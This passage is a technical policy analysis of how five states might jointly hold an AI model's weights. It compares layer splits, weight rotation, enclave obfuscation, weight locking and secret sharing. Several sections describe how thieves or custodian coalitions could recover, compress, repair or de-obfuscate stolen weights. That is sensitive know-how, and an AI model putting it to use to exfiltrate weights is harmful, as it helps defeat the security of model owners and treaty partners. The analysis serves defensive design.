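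The early layers of these networks are small. Going by the published architecture, the first four of the simple CNN's eight layers hold only about 12% of its weights, so a thief's saving can't be proportional to both the share of layers stolen and the share of weights stolen.

This experiment is only weak evidence for a joint project. It measured labelled images, while a state that already has the training data would mainly want to save computing power. It also compared the recovered layers with starting from scratch, not with using the early layers of a public model, which might have saved as much. Recovering the layers this way also depends heavily on ideal measurements. With realistic noise, the attack recovered about a third of the first layer's weights in another network and under 2% of the second layer's. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that their methods would scale to large language models.

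Recovered weights needn't be exact to be useful. An approximate copy of the simple CNN, built from 5,000 simulated measurements, matched the original's accuracy, while exact recovery could take more than 150,000. Small errors often disappear as the network runs, because rounding removes them or a later step turns both the right and the wrong value into zero.

### A small, damaged copy of the whole model

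Storing a model's weights less precisely can make its file much smaller. Engineers normally use 16 bits for each weight. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed two open models much further by replacing groups of weights with the nearest match from a short list of typical groups. They then trained the models further to repair the damage, much as engineers do after pruning a model. The losses are measured on web text, and random guessing would score 25% on MMLU.

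| Model | Bits per weight | Size of the copy | MMLU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 100% | 56.5% | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 13% | 55.5% | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 7% | 54.9% | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 4% | 48.4% | 4.27 |
| | Random weights | | 25.6% | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 100% | 70.5% | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 19% | 65.5% | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 14% | 61.2% | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 9% | 48.5% | 3.22 |
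| | Random weights | | 27.4% | 6.00 |

Repairing the smaller model used 1 billion tokens, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion in its original training, and repairing the larger one used only 50 million. At the smaller model's ratio, repairing a copy of a $6.6 billion model would cost about $1 million. In the control rows, models that started from random weights and got the same training scored no better than chance, so almost all the restored knowledge came from the compressed weights.

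The claim that a copy at 1.15 bits loses almost nothing is overstated. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points, but its loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which raised perplexity by about half. At 2.03 bits, perplexity rose by only 5%, so a copy an eighth the size of the original is close to intact by both measures. The paper reports no tests of mathematics or programming, the abilities that recovered most slowly in pruned models.

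Larger models may compress even better. Llama-3-70B's weights stayed close to their original values when compressed to only 0.1 bits each, but Brown and colleagues didn't run the compressed model, so its performance is unknown.

The analysis of theft assumes that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. That is plausible for a thief with one shard of five, but the analysis includes no test of it. If the assumption is false for a thief with four shards, splitting the layers offers little protection against partial theft.

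### Leaks add up

A thief doesn't need a minimum number of shards from a layer split, because each one can reduce the remaining training. This makes small leaks matter. Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance per year of leaking its shard, and the leaks are independent. Over ten years the chances are:

| Shards leaked | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least one | 64% |
| At least two | 23% |
| At least three | 5% |
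| All five | 0.02% |

If the pieces were useless until someone had three of them, the custodians would have a 95% chance of losing nothing of value over the decade. With layer shards, they are more likely than not to lose something useful, though how useful depends on R(1). Leaks to different thieves add up only if the thieves trade or share what they have.

A leak to another custodian does more damage than one to an outsider, because custodians already hold shards. If C's shard reaches the other four, they have the complete model and C loses its veto, perhaps without knowing it. If it reaches only D and E, they hold 60 layers between them instead of 40, so two states can do what used to take three.

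Custodians can't revoke a leaked shard. A thief can spend years collecting the rest unless the custodians periodically re-randomise the shards so that pieces from different dates no longer fit together.

Custodians may at least be able to trace a leak to the site it came from, though this wouldn't make the leaked shard less useful. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit mark in one layer's weights, enough to identify a site and a date, and could still read it after a short round of further training. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

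### Old shards in a new version

Developers keep training a model after its first release, and a thief may end up with layers from different versions. Whether those layers still work together depends partly on how far the weights have moved. One way to measure this is to divide the length of the change by the length of the original weights:

δ = ‖w_new − w_old‖ / ‖w_old‖

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) measured it for two kinds of update. Mid-training trained the models on an extra 27 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and science. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for correct answers. The table adds results from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, and *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of combining fine-tuned versions of a decision model.

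| Update | Model | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Granite-3.3, 8 billion weights | 17.5% |
| Mid-training | Nemotron-H, 8 billion weights | 11.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H | 0.03% |
| Reinforcement learning | A 14-billion-weight model, main weights | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Decision model | 0.4% |

The number of weights that changed is harder to interpret. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning typically leaves at least 70% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, often leaves only 5% to 15% unchanged. The decision model's fine-tuning left 2% to 7% of the values identical in most of the parts sampled, yet the weights moved by only 0.4%.

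Rounding explains much of this. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of stored values changed per step of reinforcement learning in six open models. The usual 16-bit format keeps so few digits that most updates are too small to change the stored value. But the changes build up, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes more weights the longer it continues. How far the weights have moved is probably a better guide to whether old layers still fit than how many have changed.

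Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, swapped a fifth of the layers, the same proportion as one custodian's shard, between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-13B. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance on MMLU fell by 0.001 when they swapped the first fifth and by 0.002 when they swapped the last, and rose by 0.003 when they swapped middle layers. Both versions presumably knew most of the facts MMLU tests, so the result is better evidence of whether the layers work together than of whether a model with some old layers keeps the new version's skills.

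Layers from two versions of a model can work together even when both versions have been fine-tuned. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that takes its first and last layers from a version fine-tuned on a language and its middle layers from one fine-tuned on mathematics. Blending the layers where the two sets meet brought no clear benefit. However, the fine-tuning was short, so the two versions had little time to diverge.

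There is one counter-example, from speech recognition. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined original layers with layers from the first steps of fine-tuning. At high learning rates some models briefly became much worse at recognising speech, and the old and new layers fitted together badly. The fit had generally improved by the tenth step, as the models recovered. A finished version would rarely be in such a state, so this is a small obstacle for a thief.

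There is less evidence about larger updates such as mid-training. Runwal and colleagues blended Granite's weights from before and after mid-training in different proportions. The blended model's score on mathematics problems rose steadily from 17% to 76% as the share of new weights grew, without a sharp drop that would have suggested the versions were incompatible. But they blended all the layers equally, which isn't the same as joining 20 old layers to 80 new ones. Mid-training also changed the output of Granite's final layer considerably on mathematics problems, while reinforcement learning hardly changed any layer's output. An old copy of E's shard may therefore become outdated sooner than the others, though a thief could probably refit it with some training.

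Old shards should be of little use in a model retrained from a new random initialization. *ZipLLM* (2025) compared the stored bits of 311 models and found that versions of the same model cluster together, while unrelated models differ at almost every bit position. The members would have to pay for a full training run to make a leak obsolete this way.

A thief who has a complete old version needs to steal much less of the new one. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) stored the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version in 3 gigabytes, less than a fifth of the size of the full file. Even part of the difference helps. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) tested this on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Keeping a random selection of the weight changes in each layer, probably about a sixth of them, recovered 26% to 61%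 of the improvement from fine-tuning.

### Three leaks of equal size

Suppose 48 gigabytes of the imaginary 120-billion-weight model leak, which is a fifth of its full size. The leak could contain 20 complete layers, a fifth of the weights in each of the 100 layers, or a copy of the whole model at 3.2 bits per weight.

| Leak | Nearest measurement | Still inference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 complete layers | Small GPT-2 models that started from half of a larger model's layers needed about half the training | What a fifth of the layers saves in a large model, and how much position matters |
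| A fifth of every layer | Small models that started from selected parts of a larger one reached a lower loss than models that started from random numbers | Whether a slice nobody selected for usefulness helps as much |
| Everything at 3.2 bits | Qwen2-7B scored 65.5% on MMLU at 3.01 bits, against 70.5% for the original | Mathematics, programming and very large models |

No published experiment seems to have compared all three leaks from the same model, but the low-precision copy is almost certainly worth the most. The thief would have a working model after a repair costing perhaps $1 million. A thief with 20 complete layers would still have to spend $3.3 billion, even if those layers halved the cost of a $6.6 billion training run.

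The other two are harder to rank. The measurement for a slice of every layer comes from *PanGu-π Pro* (2024), which chose the most important layers and neurons for its small models, whereas a custodian's slice would be whatever the treaty assigned. A slice covers the model's full depth, which might help a thief train a narrower version of it. But the weights within a layer depend on one another, and Qwen3 lost almost all its ability at mathematics and programming when researchers removed a random quarter of its neurons. A thief with a fifth of every layer would be missing far more. Complete layers still perform their original calculation, so they are probably the better head start, especially if they come from the beginning of the network.

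No custodian in a layer split can alone leak a low-precision copy of the whole model, because none of them has all the weights. The site that trained the model could, and so could anyone who assembled the shards for testing. Each custodian could compress its own shard from 48 gigabytes to just under 10, and the five compressed shards would together form a low-precision copy of the model. A treaty that forbids members to copy their shards should therefore cover inexact copies too. Making the weights harder to compress would not be much of a substitute, since Brown and colleagues tried special training for this and it made compression only 3% to 10% harder.

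## Changing the weights so that shards are harder to use

A stolen layer shard stays useful for years because it still fits the layers around it. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, from the company Pluralis Research, describes a design in which neighbouring custodians regularly change their weights in matching ways, so the joint model answers as before but shards copied on different dates don't work together. Other researchers have disguised the weights, kept a small private part out of reach, or made a model take more compute to retrain. They mostly wanted to protect a company's model from strangers with modest budgets, whereas a state in a joint project already holds a fifth of the model and can do a great deal of training.

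### Two matrices that cancel

Suppose that B's last operation multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix V, and C's first operation multiplies the result by a matrix U. B draws a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, which undoes whatever T does. B replaces V with VT and sends the random pair to C, which replaces U with T⁻¹U. Both then delete T and T⁻¹. Because

VT · T⁻¹U = VU,

the two shards together still do the same calculation.

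In a two-by-two example, T could be the rotation (0.6, 0.8 / −0.8, 0.6), where the slash separates the rows. B starts with the list (1, 1):

| Shards used | B's matrix | B sends | C's matrix | C's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 2, 1 / 1, 0 | (3, 1) | 1, 2 / 0, 1 | (3, 7) |
| Both new | 0.4, 2.2 / 0.6, 0.8 | (1, 3) | 0.6, 0.4 / 0.8, 2.2 | (3, 7) |
| B old, C new | 2, 1 / 1, 0 | (3, 1) | 0.6, 0.4 / 0.8, 2.2 | (2.6, 3.4) |
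| B new, C old | 0.4, 2.2 / 0.6, 0.8 | (1, 3) | 1, 2 / 0, 1 | (1, 5) |

The two new shards together give the original result, even though B now sends C a different list. Combining an old shard with a new one gives a wrong result, and in a real model every later layer would then work from wrong input.

The custodians repeat this in regular rounds, multiplying each new random matrix into weights that already contain the earlier ones. To join B's shard from round 10 with C's from round 50, a thief needs the product of the 40 matrices drawn since round 10. Even a thief who took part in both rounds has seen only the last of those 40. Shards from consecutive rounds are still easy to join, so the design makes anyone who leaves and rejoins wait two rounds.

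A transformer's running sum strengthens the protection. The sum bypasses each layer's calculation, so when the lists change form at both ends of a shard, the shard needs an extra matrix to convert the sum from the incoming form to the outgoing one. Because that matrix depends on both boundaries, a copied shard has to match both of its neighbours. In a network without skip connections, a thief could match one boundary at a time, using pairs of neighbours copied on different dates.

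The custodians also have to multiply the random matrices into trained weights on at least one side of each boundary. If both sides kept them as separate steps at the edges of their shards, a thief could delete those steps.

### What regular changes cost

*Unextractable Protocol Models* reports that changing the weights of Llama-3.2-1B every 30 seconds added about 3% to the delay, 0.1% to data traffic and 10% to GPU memory use. In training, a change every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to memory use.

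States could make do with a daily change, which would reduce the delay to almost nothing. The extra matrices would still take up memory. Each layer stores four of them, each with as many numbers as the square of the model's width. A standard layer has about 12 times that many numbers, so the four matrices would add about a third to its size.

When the weights were stored in the usual 16-bit formats, rounding errors built up over thousands of changes until the test models became unusable. Applying every change to a high-precision master copy on disk, and making the working copy from that, kept the accumulated error negligible over 10,000 changes. At eight bytes per weight, the master copy of a 24-billion-weight shard takes up 192 gigabytes, and the custodian has to guard the master copy as carefully as the working copy.

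The method also restricts how the members can train. They can't use the popular Adam optimizer, because it stores squares of past corrections, and squaring loses the signs needed to convert them to the new form. With the Muon optimizer and pure rotations, three sizes of GPT-2 ended within 0.01 of the loss they reached when their weights weren't changed. All these tests ran on single machines, so the overhead of coordinating changes between real sites is unknown.

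### Repairing shards from different dates

A thief with a full set of mismatched shards can try to train them back into a working model. To measure how much this saves, the paper defines an excludability ratio,

E = C(M′) / C(M),

where C(M) is the compute the participants spent training their model and C(M′) is everything an attacker spends to get one of about the same quality, including the cost of taking part. It resembles completion hardness, but it covers any mixture of stolen, mismatched and missing weights. A ratio of 1 means that the attacker gained nothing from taking part, and a ratio near 0 means that the model is as good as stolen.

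The paper suggests that any ratio above 0.1 is probably enough to keep a model out of attackers' reach. That may be true when the attackers are small groups among many volunteers. But for a model that cost $6.6 billion to train, a ratio of 0.1 comes to $660 million, and four states splitting that might well pay $165 million each.

To test the repair, the researchers gave every layer of Llama-3.2-1B random changes from a different round. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained one. They then trained it on ordinary web text. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80%. Random matrices that stretched the lists as well as rotating them made repair slightly harder, but strong stretching also ruined the joint training.

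If 60% held for a $6.6 billion model, the repair would cost about $4 billion. The actual cost would probably be lower, partly because the test mismatched every boundary between the model's 16 layers, whereas a thief with five shards of 20 layers would have only four mismatched boundaries, with long runs of intact layers between them. The researchers found that the best learning rate for the repair was close to the one for adjusting a finished model when few boundaries were mismatched, but close to the one for training from scratch when many were. This suggests that repairing many boundaries overwrote much of what the layers had learned.

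They also used ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, but the thief lacks only one matrix per boundary. In the imaginary model, each matrix contains 100 million numbers, so four boundaries require 400 million, about 0.3% of the model. Finding them may be difficult, but the paper reports no attempt that concentrated on them, so 60% is an upper bound on the resources needed for repair.

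The comparison run was also short. Training from scratch to a perplexity of 17 took 20 billion tokens, while Meta reported using up to 9 trillion for the original model. Repairing the model to that perplexity took roughly 16 billion tokens, or 0.2% of Meta's figure. The repaired model probably lacked many of the original's abilities. The 60% and 80% are shares of a small training run, so they can't simply be applied to the cost of a fully trained model.

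### The same design in the hands of five states

*Unextractable Protocol Models* assumes a large crowd in which any attacker controls a small fraction p of the computers. The system assigns computers to shards at random, with R copies of each of S shards running at once. Over T rounds, the chance that the attacker sees every shard within three consecutive rounds is roughly

(T − 2)(3pR)^S.

With p at 0.1%, ten copies and 20 shards, the formula gives a chance of about 3 in 10²⁵ over a million rounds. That chance is reassuringly low only while 3pR is small, below about 0.2. Two states out of five control 40% of the sites, which raises 3pR to 1.2 even with a single copy of each shard. If a treaty reassigned the five shards by lot at every round, two states acting together would have an 18% chance of seeing all five within three rounds, so the custodians should keep the same shards.

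Regularly changing the weights protects fixed shards against slow theft. If the weights change daily, two leaked shards fit together only if they leaked within about a day of each other, whereas unchanged shards fit together no matter when they leaked. A single leaked shard is still as useful as before, because a thief who has to train all the layers around it can train them to fit whatever form it is in.

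The protection is much weaker against the custodians themselves. B and C are supposed to delete each random matrix after using it, but nobody can check that they did. Suppose C's shard from last year leaks to the other four. If B and D kept the matrices for C's two boundaries, they can convert the old shard to fit the current shards. If the four kept their own old shards instead, they can assemble last year's model.

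Someone can also calculate the missing matrix directly if they have recorded the activations at one boundary for the same text in two different rounds. The paper acknowledges that the excludability ratio would then be close to zero. It describes this as impractical in a large crowd, where the system sends each text to a randomly chosen set of computers. In a five-state chain, however, every query passes through every custodian, and any member can submit the same text twice. The calculation needs about as many tokens as the model's width, which is seven queries of 1,500 tokens in the imaginary model. Rotations also preserve the length of every list and the angle between any two, so extensive records of different texts may contain further clues, though the paper doesn't test this.

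None of this affects a coalition that never had C's shard. Its members' own shards fit together, and they can train a replacement for C's that fits whatever form the lists have that day. The paper's appendix acknowledges this case. If an attacker holds most of the weights and can train the rest with a fraction α of the original compute, the excludability ratio is α with or without the random changes, so the changes don't strengthen a lone custodian's veto.

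Regular changes also complicate recovery after an accident. If C's site burns down, C's backup from last month no longer fits the others' current shards. C could apply every change to the backup as well, but the backup would then have to stay connected. Alternatively, all five custodians could store copies from the same date, but a thief could then collect a matching set over time. Outside inspection becomes harder too, because nobody can assemble the weights to examine them. The paper recommends that participants monitor the model's behaviour jointly, and a treaty would have to set out how.

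### Disguised weights with the key in an enclave

Sending activations between capitals is slow, and altering the weights well enough could make it unnecessary. All the altered layers could sit in one data centre, with each custodian keeping the key to its own layers in a secure enclave there. A custodian could then stop the model by withdrawing its key. But the host would have the altered weights permanently and could take as long as it likes to work out the real ones.

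Researchers designed these schemes for companies that want to run a private model on a customer's device. To save time, the enclave sends a disguised weight matrix to a fast processor outside, which multiplies the data by it. The enclave then corrects the result. The correction must take much less computation than the multiplication, or there is no reason to use the outside processor.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show why this is hard. Adding a completely random number to every weight would hide the matrix well, but the enclave would then have to calculate the effect of all those random numbers, which takes as much work as the original multiplication. Practical schemes therefore use cheaper changes. They shuffle a matrix's columns, rescale them, alter a few entries, or add a low-rank matrix, which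 is a large matrix built from a few columns and rows. Zhou and colleagues proved that any sequence of these four operations, however long, reduces to one form:

(W + S + L) D Π

W is the real matrix, S the few altered entries, L the low-rank matrix, D the rescaling and Π the shuffle. An attack on this form therefore applies to the whole family.

They built an attack that worked on all five published schemes they tried and on the combined form. They tested it on four models of up to 1.5 billion weights, each adapted from a public model to a classification task. The attacker knew the public model and had at most 1% of the task's training data.

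| What the attacker has | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The model's answers only | 62.5% |
| Disguised weights, used as they are | 40–41% |
| Disguised weights, after the attack | 90.0–90.6% |
| The real weights | 91.1% |

In the second row, an attacker who trains directly on the disguised weights does worse than one without them, so a designer who tests only that attack will conclude that the disguise works. But shuffling and rescaling leave the proportions within each column unchanged, altering a few entries barely affects them, and an attacker can isolate and remove an added low-rank matrix by comparing several disguised versions. The columns still resemble those of the public model closely enough for the attacker to match them up.

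One of the broken schemes, ArrowCloak, came with a mathematical argument for its security. Its designers, who published it in 2025 after breaking earlier disguises, linked it to Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and use in encryption. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. The designers had rewritten ArrowCloak to look like Learning with Errors, but a security proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors.

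ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of one secret column to every column of the matrix. Liu and colleagues used the pattern this leaves to recover at least 99.9% of the hidden column order in six tests, using only the public starting model and the disguised weights. Their rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

Using more secret columns weakened the attack but added work for the enclave. With 512 of them in a model 768 numbers wide, the attack still recovered nearly all of the column order, but the rebuilt model agreed with the original only 48% of the time on a two-way choice. However, with that many secret columns, the enclave needs about a third more arithmetic to correct the result of multiplying by a square matrix than to do the multiplication itself.

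*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on a different shortcut. Some schemes also hide the data they send to the fast processor by adding random noise, whose effect the enclave later subtracts. Calculating that effect afresh each time is slow, so the enclave prepares a small set of noise patterns in advance and mixes them in new proportions for each query. Because all the noise comes from the same few patterns, someone who records enough exchanges can separate it from the data. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in about six minutes, and it scaled to models of 405 billion weights. Unlike the attacks on disguised weights, it needs no related public model, so training a joint model from random numbers would not prevent it.

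Two other systems use prepared patterns to check that the processor computed correctly, and the researchers bypassed those checks. In a joint project, the data centre's host could use such a weakness to alter the model's calculations without the other custodians noticing.

Frequent key changes hinder a thief who collects layer shards, but they can weaken these disguises. Each new key gives the host another disguised version of the same weights, and Zhou and colleagues found that comparing the versions can make the weights easier to recover.

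They also proposed a stronger disguise that mixes several columns together and several rows together. It took about as long to run as ArrowCloak, and their existing attack on it produced copies whose average accuracy was about what an attacker could get from answers alone. The disguised weights still leaked some information on one task, where the copy built from them scored 67%, against 51% from answers alone. They claim no guarantee for the new disguise and didn't adapt the attack to it.

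A treaty would therefore rely on either a disguise that has a sound security argument but is too slow to use, or a faster one that nobody has broken yet. The second is a poor basis for a long agreement, since a break in 2035 would expose weights that the host copied in 2027. Recent server chips can run whole calculations inside an enclave, which removes the need for a disguise, but the members would then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

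### A private part around a public base

Disguises and partial shielding are both applied after training, when what the model learned from private data has spread through all its weights. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the root cause of the failures that Zhang and colleagues found in partly shielded image classifiers. It proposes deciding what will be secret before training starts.

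TEESlice uses an unchanged public model as its base and adds small private parts, called slices, that take the output of one layer and feed a correction into a later one. It trains only the slices on the private data. Training begins with more slices than the enclave can hold, then repeatedly deletes the least important ones and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original. When the model runs, the slices stay in the enclave and the fast processor does most of the base's arithmetic. An attacker learns nothing new from the base because it is already public.

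On five image networks and four datasets, the enclave had to do 3.4% of the computation on average. An attacker's copies were 1.3 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone, compared with 3.9 times for the best earlier design. In further tests with up to 30,000 queries, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between this design and hiding the whole model.

For language models, the slices are the small added matrices used in LoRA training. Attention is harder to mask because it multiplies two private lists together, and the usual masks can't hide both efficiently. The design replaces some attention blocks with a simpler kind that is easier to mask but performs worse. Each use needs fresh masks; otherwise, the design would have the weakness that Saini and colleagues exploited.

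A joint project could adopt this plan by giving every member the same base model and putting everything the members want to control into slices. A coalition without the slices would then have exactly the base model, so the loss from a refusal would be easy to measure in advance. Li and colleagues tested attackers who had less than 1% as many examples as the private training data, but project members trying to replace the slices would probably have all of it. Training small additions to a finished model takes little compute, so a state that holds only slices would normally have a weak veto.

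The plan works better if a custodian trains its slices on data that the others can't get, such as classified or medical records. It could also work if the slices came from a very long training run, but then they would probably have to be large.

Slices exchange data with the base throughout the network, so running them in different capitals would cause the same kind of delay as a cross-layer split. To avoid this, the slices would have to run in enclaves beside the base, and their owners would have to trust enclaves on another state's territory.

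### Weights that are expensive to retrain

A coalition replaces a missing shard by training, so the custodians might try to make the model hard to train. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, addresses the related problem of publishing a model that anyone can run but few can afford to adapt.

They first explain why simple tricks fail. Random matrices that cancel, like those between B and C, don't stop someone who holds both sides from the same date, because that person can multiply the sides together and split the product again in a standard way. Searching for weights that resist training is also difficult, since the defender has to find them by training. In a small experiment with 29 penalty strengths, the search never found weights that were both far from the originals and equivalent to them, even though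 such weights exist.

Their own method, DLR-Lock, uses a difference between running a model and training it. A running model can discard each intermediate result once the next step has used it, but training has to keep or recalculate those results to work out the corrections to the weights. DLR-Lock therefore replaces the feed-forward part of every layer with a chain of about 145 thin layers that does nearly the same calculation with about the same number of weights. The thin layers first learn to imitate the part they replace, and then the whole locked model learns to match the original's predictions.

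Locking Qwen3-0.6B left its perplexity on web text unchanged at 14.9 but lowered its MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8%. Locking an 8-billion-weight model made it slower to process prompts, from 2.35 times as long for prompts of 1,000 tokens to 1.2 times as long for prompts of 32,000.

Adapting the small locked model to new text was harder. Its training broke down at the highest learning rate tested. At its best rate, it needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the unlocked model to reach the same loss, and each token took a third more arithmetic because of the recalculation, so the total arithmetic was 6.4 times as much. The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best loss.

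An attacker can also undo the lock by training ordinary layers to imitate the thin ones. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this costs about as much as the locking did. That deters someone who wants to adapt a model once, but the two locking steps used only about 2.9 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the 36 trillion that Qwen3's developers reported for the original training. If that ratio held for a model that cost $6.6 billion to train, unlocking it would cost about half a million dollars. The ratio would probably be higher for a large model, since small ones are trained on unusually many tokens for their size, but a state could easily afford even a hundred times that sum.

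In a layer split, locking would make it harder for a coalition to train a substitute for C's layers, because the corrections would have to pass back through D's and E's locked layers. The coalition could avoid most of this difficulty by unlocking its own shards first. If D had kept records of C's outputs, the coalition could avoid the rest by training the substitute directly on those outputs.

Locking would also hinder the members, who will want to keep training the model. They could keep an unlocked original for training, but whoever guarded it would hold the complete model. If each custodian kept an unlocked version of its own shard, a coalition would not need to undo the lock.

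## Secret sharing of stored weights compared with layer shards

Random matrices, disguises and locks all leave each custodian holding numbers that a determined state might still use. Secret sharing instead gives each custodian an encoded piece that reveals nothing about the weights until enough custodians combine their pieces. This protects the weights much better than splitting the layers does, but only while nobody is running the model.

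### Hiding a number in a line

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, relied on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. A dealer, meaning whoever hands out the shares, draws a random slope, say 3, and calculates points on the line

y = 7 + 3x (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. At x = 1 the result is 10. At x = 2 it is 13, which becomes 2, and at x = 3 it is 16, which becomes 5. The three custodians receive 10, 2 and 5. The secret is the value at x = 0, which the dealer gives to nobody.

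Custodians 1 and 2 can work out the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 mod 11. They then subtract 3 from 10 to get 7, the line's value at 0. Either of the other two pairs of custodians would get the same line.

Custodian 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on up to a secret of 10 and a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any slope, so custodian 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share, however much computing power it has. The remainders matter because without them custodian 2 would hold 7 + 2 × 3 = 13 and could tell that the secret is odd.

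For higher thresholds the dealer uses a curve instead of a line. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola with two random coefficients. Any three points determine the parabola, while two points leave every secret equally possible. A weight stored in 16 bits is a number from 0 to 65,535, so a dealer can share a model one weight at a time. Each weight needs new random coefficients, because if the dealer reused them for two weights, a custodian could subtract one share from the other to get the difference between the weights.

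A single Shamir share is a file of random-looking numbers, so training can't make it useful. A layer shard contains some of the network's trained weights, and a thief can train new layers around them.

### Why the shares are so large

Each Shamir share is as large as the secret, and Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983), in *On Secret Sharing Systems*, proved that no perfectly secret scheme can do better. Suppose two custodians under a 3-of-5 rule have pooled their shares, and every secret is still possible. A third share then settles which secret is right. For that to work, the third share must have at least as many possible values as the secret has, and so it must be at least as long. (Strictly, the limit applies to the information in the file, so compressing the weights first would shrink the shares too.)

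A one-terabyte model (500 billion weights at two bytes each) therefore takes up five terabytes when five custodians hold Shamir shares of it. The dealer also needs two terabytes of random numbers for the coefficients.

Krawczyk (1993), in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, found a cheaper method:

1. The dealer encrypts the file with a random key.
2. The dealer turns the encrypted file into five fragments, any three of which are enough to restore it.
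3. The dealer splits the key into five Shamir shares, also with a threshold of three.
4. Each custodian gets one fragment and one key share.

The fragments come from the same kind of curve, but with data in every coefficient. The line 7 + 3x can carry two encrypted numbers, 7 and 3, instead of one secret and one random slope. The fragments are again 10, 2 and 5, and any two of them restore both numbers, so each fragment is half the size of the data. A single fragment now reveals something about the numbers, since custodian 1 can tell that they add up to 10, but this is harmless because they are encrypted.

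Under a 3-of-5 rule, each fragment is a third the size of the file. The five fragments total about 1.67 terabytes, and each custodian also stores a 32-byte share of a 256-bit key. The saving over five terabytes would matter little to a government. The more important advantage is that the custodians can later replace their key shares by exchanging a few bytes, without changing the fragments.

The saving weakens secrecy. Krawczyk proved that anyone who could learn something from two custodians' parts could also break the encryption, so the protection is as good as the cipher. If two custodians kept their fragments and somebody broke the cipher decades later, the custodians could learn up to about two thirds of the file, whereas two Shamir shares would still reveal nothing. Krawczyk considers this a small sacrifice because dealers often encrypt Shamir shares to send them, or generate the random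 numbers with a cipher-like program, and the secrecy of the shares then depends on a cipher too.

| | Layer split among five | Shamir shares, 3 of 5 | Encrypted fragments, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for a 1 TB model | 1 TB | 5 TB | 1.67 TB |
| What two custodians learn | 40% of the layers, ready to use | Nothing | Nothing unless the cipher fails |
| What one leak gives a thief | 20% of the layers, ready to use | Nothing | Nothing unless the cipher fails |
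| If a custodian leaves or destroys its part | The model stops until the others replace the layers | The others can still decrypt it | The others can still decrypt it |
| What sets the threshold | The cost of retraining | Agreement | Agreement |

Krawczyk also criticised intermediate schemes, in which shares are shorter but each leaks a little information, because the usefulness of that information is harder to measure than its amount. The same objection applies to judging a leaked layer shard by the number of weights in it.

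### Setting the threshold by agreement

A layer split can't enforce a 3-of-5 rule well. Shamir's "How to Share a Secret" begins with a similar puzzle, in which eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks and each scientist needs 252 keys, because every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock.

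If any three of five custodians must be able to run a 100-layer model, each layer can be missing from at most two of them, so at most one of the ten possible pairs lacks any given layer. If the treaty treats all pairs equally, each pair lacks at most 10 layers and holds at least 90. Two custodians would be much closer to a working model than in the ordinary five-way split, where they hold 40 layers.

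With secret sharing, the members can choose any threshold without giving smaller groups information that would help them recover the weights. Shamir points out that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group, and that the right threshold lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block it.

| Rule | Custodians needed to block decryption | Parts the custodians can afford to lose | Storage with encrypted fragments |
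|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 TB |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.67 TB |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 TB |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 TB |

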